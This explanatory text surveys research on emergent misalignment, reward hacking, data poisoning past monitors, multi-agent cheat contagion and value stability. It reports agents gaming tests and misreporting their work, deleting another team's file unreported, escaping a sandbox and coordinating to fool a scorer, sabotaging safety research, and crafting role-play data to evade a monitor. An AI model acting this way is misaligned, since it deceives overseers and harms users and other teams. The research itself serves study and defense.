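The CoinRun agents learned a goal that was too crude. Language models can also generalize far beyond what their training examples show. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant that answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

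The team's comparisons are more informative than the 20% figure. According to a talk on the work, *Emergent Misalignment*, a model trained on secure code showed no misalignment, and a model trained on insecure code showed almost none when the user had asked for that code and given a reason. So insecure code by itself doesn't have this effect. The affected model still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

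The persona selection model, which treats post-training as choosing one character from the many a network can imitate, offers an explanation. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* describes each training example as evidence about what kind of assistant would have written it. Suppose a network starts out treating a malicious assistant as 1,000 times less likely than a well-meaning one. A malicious assistant hides a flaw in 90% of its programs, while a well-meaning one makes such a mistake in 5%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and three of them multiply the odds by

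18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832.

Malice is now nearly six times more likely than good intentions. But if a user had asked for flawed code to show to a class, both assistants would have supplied it, and the odds would hardly have changed. No network does this calculation explicitly, but it shows why training on the same code could have such different effects.

Researchers have since looked for the character inside the network, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises several of these studies. One team found patterns of internal activity that predict whether a model will misbehave and can make it do so. The team called these patterns "misaligned persona" features. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different faults develop much the same internal representation of general misalignment. They argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misbehaving on one task only,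 and that it fits the training examples better.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the training schedule to try to teach a model a narrow fault without making it misbehave more broadly. They found no strong cases in which the model fitted the examples as well and behaved better elsewhere. They also found that the model's internal activity before the harmful training could partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. The model's state before this training therefore affected what it learned, as experiments that vary pretraining text also suggest.

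The effect is real, but its size is uncertain. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* complained that the largest figures came from questions the researchers had hand-picked or tests they had made to resemble the training data. In the cleanest comparisons, the open model Qwen 2.5 gave misaligned answers only 4% to 6% of the time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with the same score on the eight usual questions can misbehave in quite different ways, and that some apparent misalignment may only be lost ability. It recommends comparing each model with one trained on similar but harmless data.

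Emergent misalignment starts with bad feedback, in the form of faulty training examples, and bad generalisation makes it worse. More varied examples, the remedy for CoinRun, might not have helped, because thousands of different insecure programs would all have been consistent with the same malicious character. Giving the code an innocent purpose did help. Researchers have also restored good behaviour in affected models by training them on a few hundred harmless examples.

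### When a model learns to cheat

Developers often reward cheating by accident when they train models. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on the effects of doing so. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests, and then trained it with rewards on real programming tasks on which cheating was possible. One trick was to make the program stop early so that the test recorded a pass. This kind of cheating is specification gaming, which most researchers now call "reward hacking".

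At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. Owain Evans, who works on emergent misalignment, said in an 80,000 Hours interview that when the researchers had the model help with safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the research about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misconduct in tasks where it acted on its own.

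The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It went on cheating, but most of its other misconduct disappeared. Cheating no longer implied a dishonest character, just as writing insecure code didn't when a user had asked for it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method that can stop the cheating too. The model is trained on examples of cheating in which the prompt asks it to cheat, and it then doesn't cheat when the prompt doesn't ask it to.

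The first mistake here was in the feedback, because the tests accepted work that didn't solve the problem. Developers wouldn't need the remedy if they could write perfect tests, but tests of real work are never perfect. The remedy is useful because it can limit how far a bad lesson spreads when developers can't avoid teaching it.

### Lessons that look harmless

Developers also screen training data and remove whatever looks dangerous. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They had Claude invent training examples that were meant to corrupt a small research model and also had to get past a monitor much like the ones the company uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behaviour into fiction and role-play.

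The experiment shows that a monitor can approve every document and still let a harmful lesson through, because what a document teaches depends on the learner as well as the text. Earlier work had already produced broad misalignment from biographical facts that were each harmless on their own. But the experiment deliberately favoured the attacker. An outsider trying to poison a company's data could not normally practise against its monitor, and screening is only one of several defences. The experiment also does not show that harmful data that pass screening often arise by accident.

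This is a problem with the feedback developers receive. The monitor classified the data as safe when they weren't. Developers could improve the monitor with the examples Claude found, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest. They also need to test the trained model, because a bad lesson may show up there even if nobody noticed it in the text.

### How often current models cheat

These experiments used models that researchers had deliberately tried to corrupt. The security company Gray Swan instead tests models that developers have released. Its "Reward Hacking" benchmark, part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that nobody can train on them.

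Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the full range of results from December 2026. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
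| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among models with similar scores means little. But errors of that size could not explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. All these models were trained on vast amounts of human text, and presumably all of them can explain why deleting a colleague's file is wrong. The difference probably comes mostly from later training and its feedback, which is encouraging because developers control both.

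Good behaviour on a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside it. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

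Cybersecurity tasks seem to lead nearly every model to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on such tasks in 2026 and found that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried telling models not to cheat. He gave 22 models 23 tasks each, under three sets of instructions, and had all 1,518 attempts checked individually. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. In many of the remaining passes, they had looked up a published solution or read the answer from the testing system's files. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still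 passed some tasks by cheating, and in four models the instructions sometimes made cheating more common.

Some of the original 33% may have been a misunderstanding, since looking things up is a normal way to solve a problem. Missing information can't explain the remaining 8.5%, because those models had read the rule and still broke it. Either earlier rewards had taught them that passing matters more than obeying, or they never had a motive strong enough to stop them. Byrnes, who predicts indifference and deception from agents without social drives, would expect the second explanation, but these results fit both. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give the same rewards to two systems that differ only in whether they have a built-in social drive, and nobody yet knows how to build such a drive.

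Agents do cheat in everyday work, but much less often. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions, or about 170, and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. A rate of 2% is high for a tool that people rely on to report its own mistakes.

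Researchers find rarer but more serious failures when they construct high-stakes situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sabotaged code and assisted with fraud.

### Learning from bad company

Another new condition is the presence of other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

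Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. The cheating also carried over to other work. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

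The feedback in these experiments was poor because the rule about visible tests encouraged cheating. But the agents that hardly ever cheated alone passed the kind of test developers normally rely on, and a single example from a colleague changed their behavior. Developers who want to know whether an agent is honest therefore have to test it in groups, including groups with a dishonest member.

### Whether the models have stable values at all

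All these tests assume that a model has values which might or might not hold. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, question that assumption. They argue that before anyone can ask whether a system has the right values, its choices must meet four conditions:

- Stability: rewording a situation without changing any relevant fact doesn't change the choice.
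- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the choice may switch at some point, but it doesn't switch back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the system makes the same choice nearly every time it faces the same situation.
- Pareto viability: if everybody involved prefers one option and the system is allowed to take it, it does.

The study tested nine models on three dilemmas. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In another, a support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the last, a customer of a financial service asks how it uses her data, and the agent is supposed to send her a link instead of answering. Each dilemma came in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and each model faced every combination 100 times. Another 1,000 runs for each dilemma added facts that settled what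 the agent should do.

For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often they took an action by more than 50 percentage points somewhere in the tests. The largest change was 99 points, which means that a model nearly always acted under one wording and almost never under another. Each condition gets a score, and the overall score is

C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4),

so that a zero on any condition makes the whole score zero. The averages over the three dilemmas ran from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, and a model that did well on one dilemma often did badly on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the question about data.

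Claude Sonnet 4.6 held its value firmly, answering the customer's question about her data almost every time, whatever the wording or the stakes. But it often still answered when the reason for doing so was gone, after the legal team had warned it that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online. It scored 0.43 on these settled cases, which means it chose correctly about 70% of the time, since the score is twice the share of correct choices minus one.

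Libert and colleagues conclude that language-model agents may not be the kind of thing that can have aligned values, which goes beyond their evidence. They chose dilemmas with two defensible answers, and people waver over such cases too, though nobody tested people on these ones. Three models scored 0.99 or 1.00 on the leak. In a separate test that tempted models to trade on inside information, three of the seven models refused essentially every time, however much randomness the researchers allowed in their answers. Clear cases seem to produce stable behaviour in at least some models. The nine models are also older than the best ones in Gray Swan's tests.

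The paper leaves two explanations open. A model may have consistent values that its wording-sensitive answers reveal imperfectly, or it may have no consistent values. If it has them, the sensitivity to wording is weak generalisation, and training on many wordings of the same case should help, much as moving the coin did. If it has none, better lessons won't create them, and developers will have to rely on limiting what the agents can do.

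### Good behaviour that spreads

A few good examples might suggest to a model that it has a decent character, just as a few bad ones can suggest a malicious one. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for 80,000 Hours, calls this "emergent alignment". Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to give users ethical advice made it less likely to blackmail anyone, and OpenAI's rewards for beneficial traits improved behaviour in other areas too. Emergent alignment would explain both results. In each case, as with the insecure code, the training covered a narrow range of situations, and the model behaved as if it had learned what sort of character it was.

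The experiments also count against the idea that reliable values need a special drive from the start. The models had no innate sympathy, yet they applied a lesson to situations it hadn't covered. But they had already read a great deal about ethical people, so the experiments provide little evidence about a learner that has only rewards.

AI agents can now do some of this work without human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten failures in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around the rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve the models' scores on several safety tests at once without making the models much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures.

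Chen and colleagues checked in several ways that the agents had not just learned to pass the tests. They held out one benchmark, and the improvements carried over to it. They also audited the trained models and tried the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best methods did better than ideas collected from 28 human researchers. This is good evidence that careful feedback can repair a value that the first round of training got wrong, and that the repair carries over to at least some new situations.

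The research is weaker evidence about whether learned values hold under pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers didn't test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where models learn to cheat. The training may also have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and the audits only approximate what a model would do in the real world.

The method also needs a failure that someone already knows how to measure. Evans's research found a failure that few people would have thought to look for. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, the company that made it, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Users couldn't notice this because each saw only one estimate.
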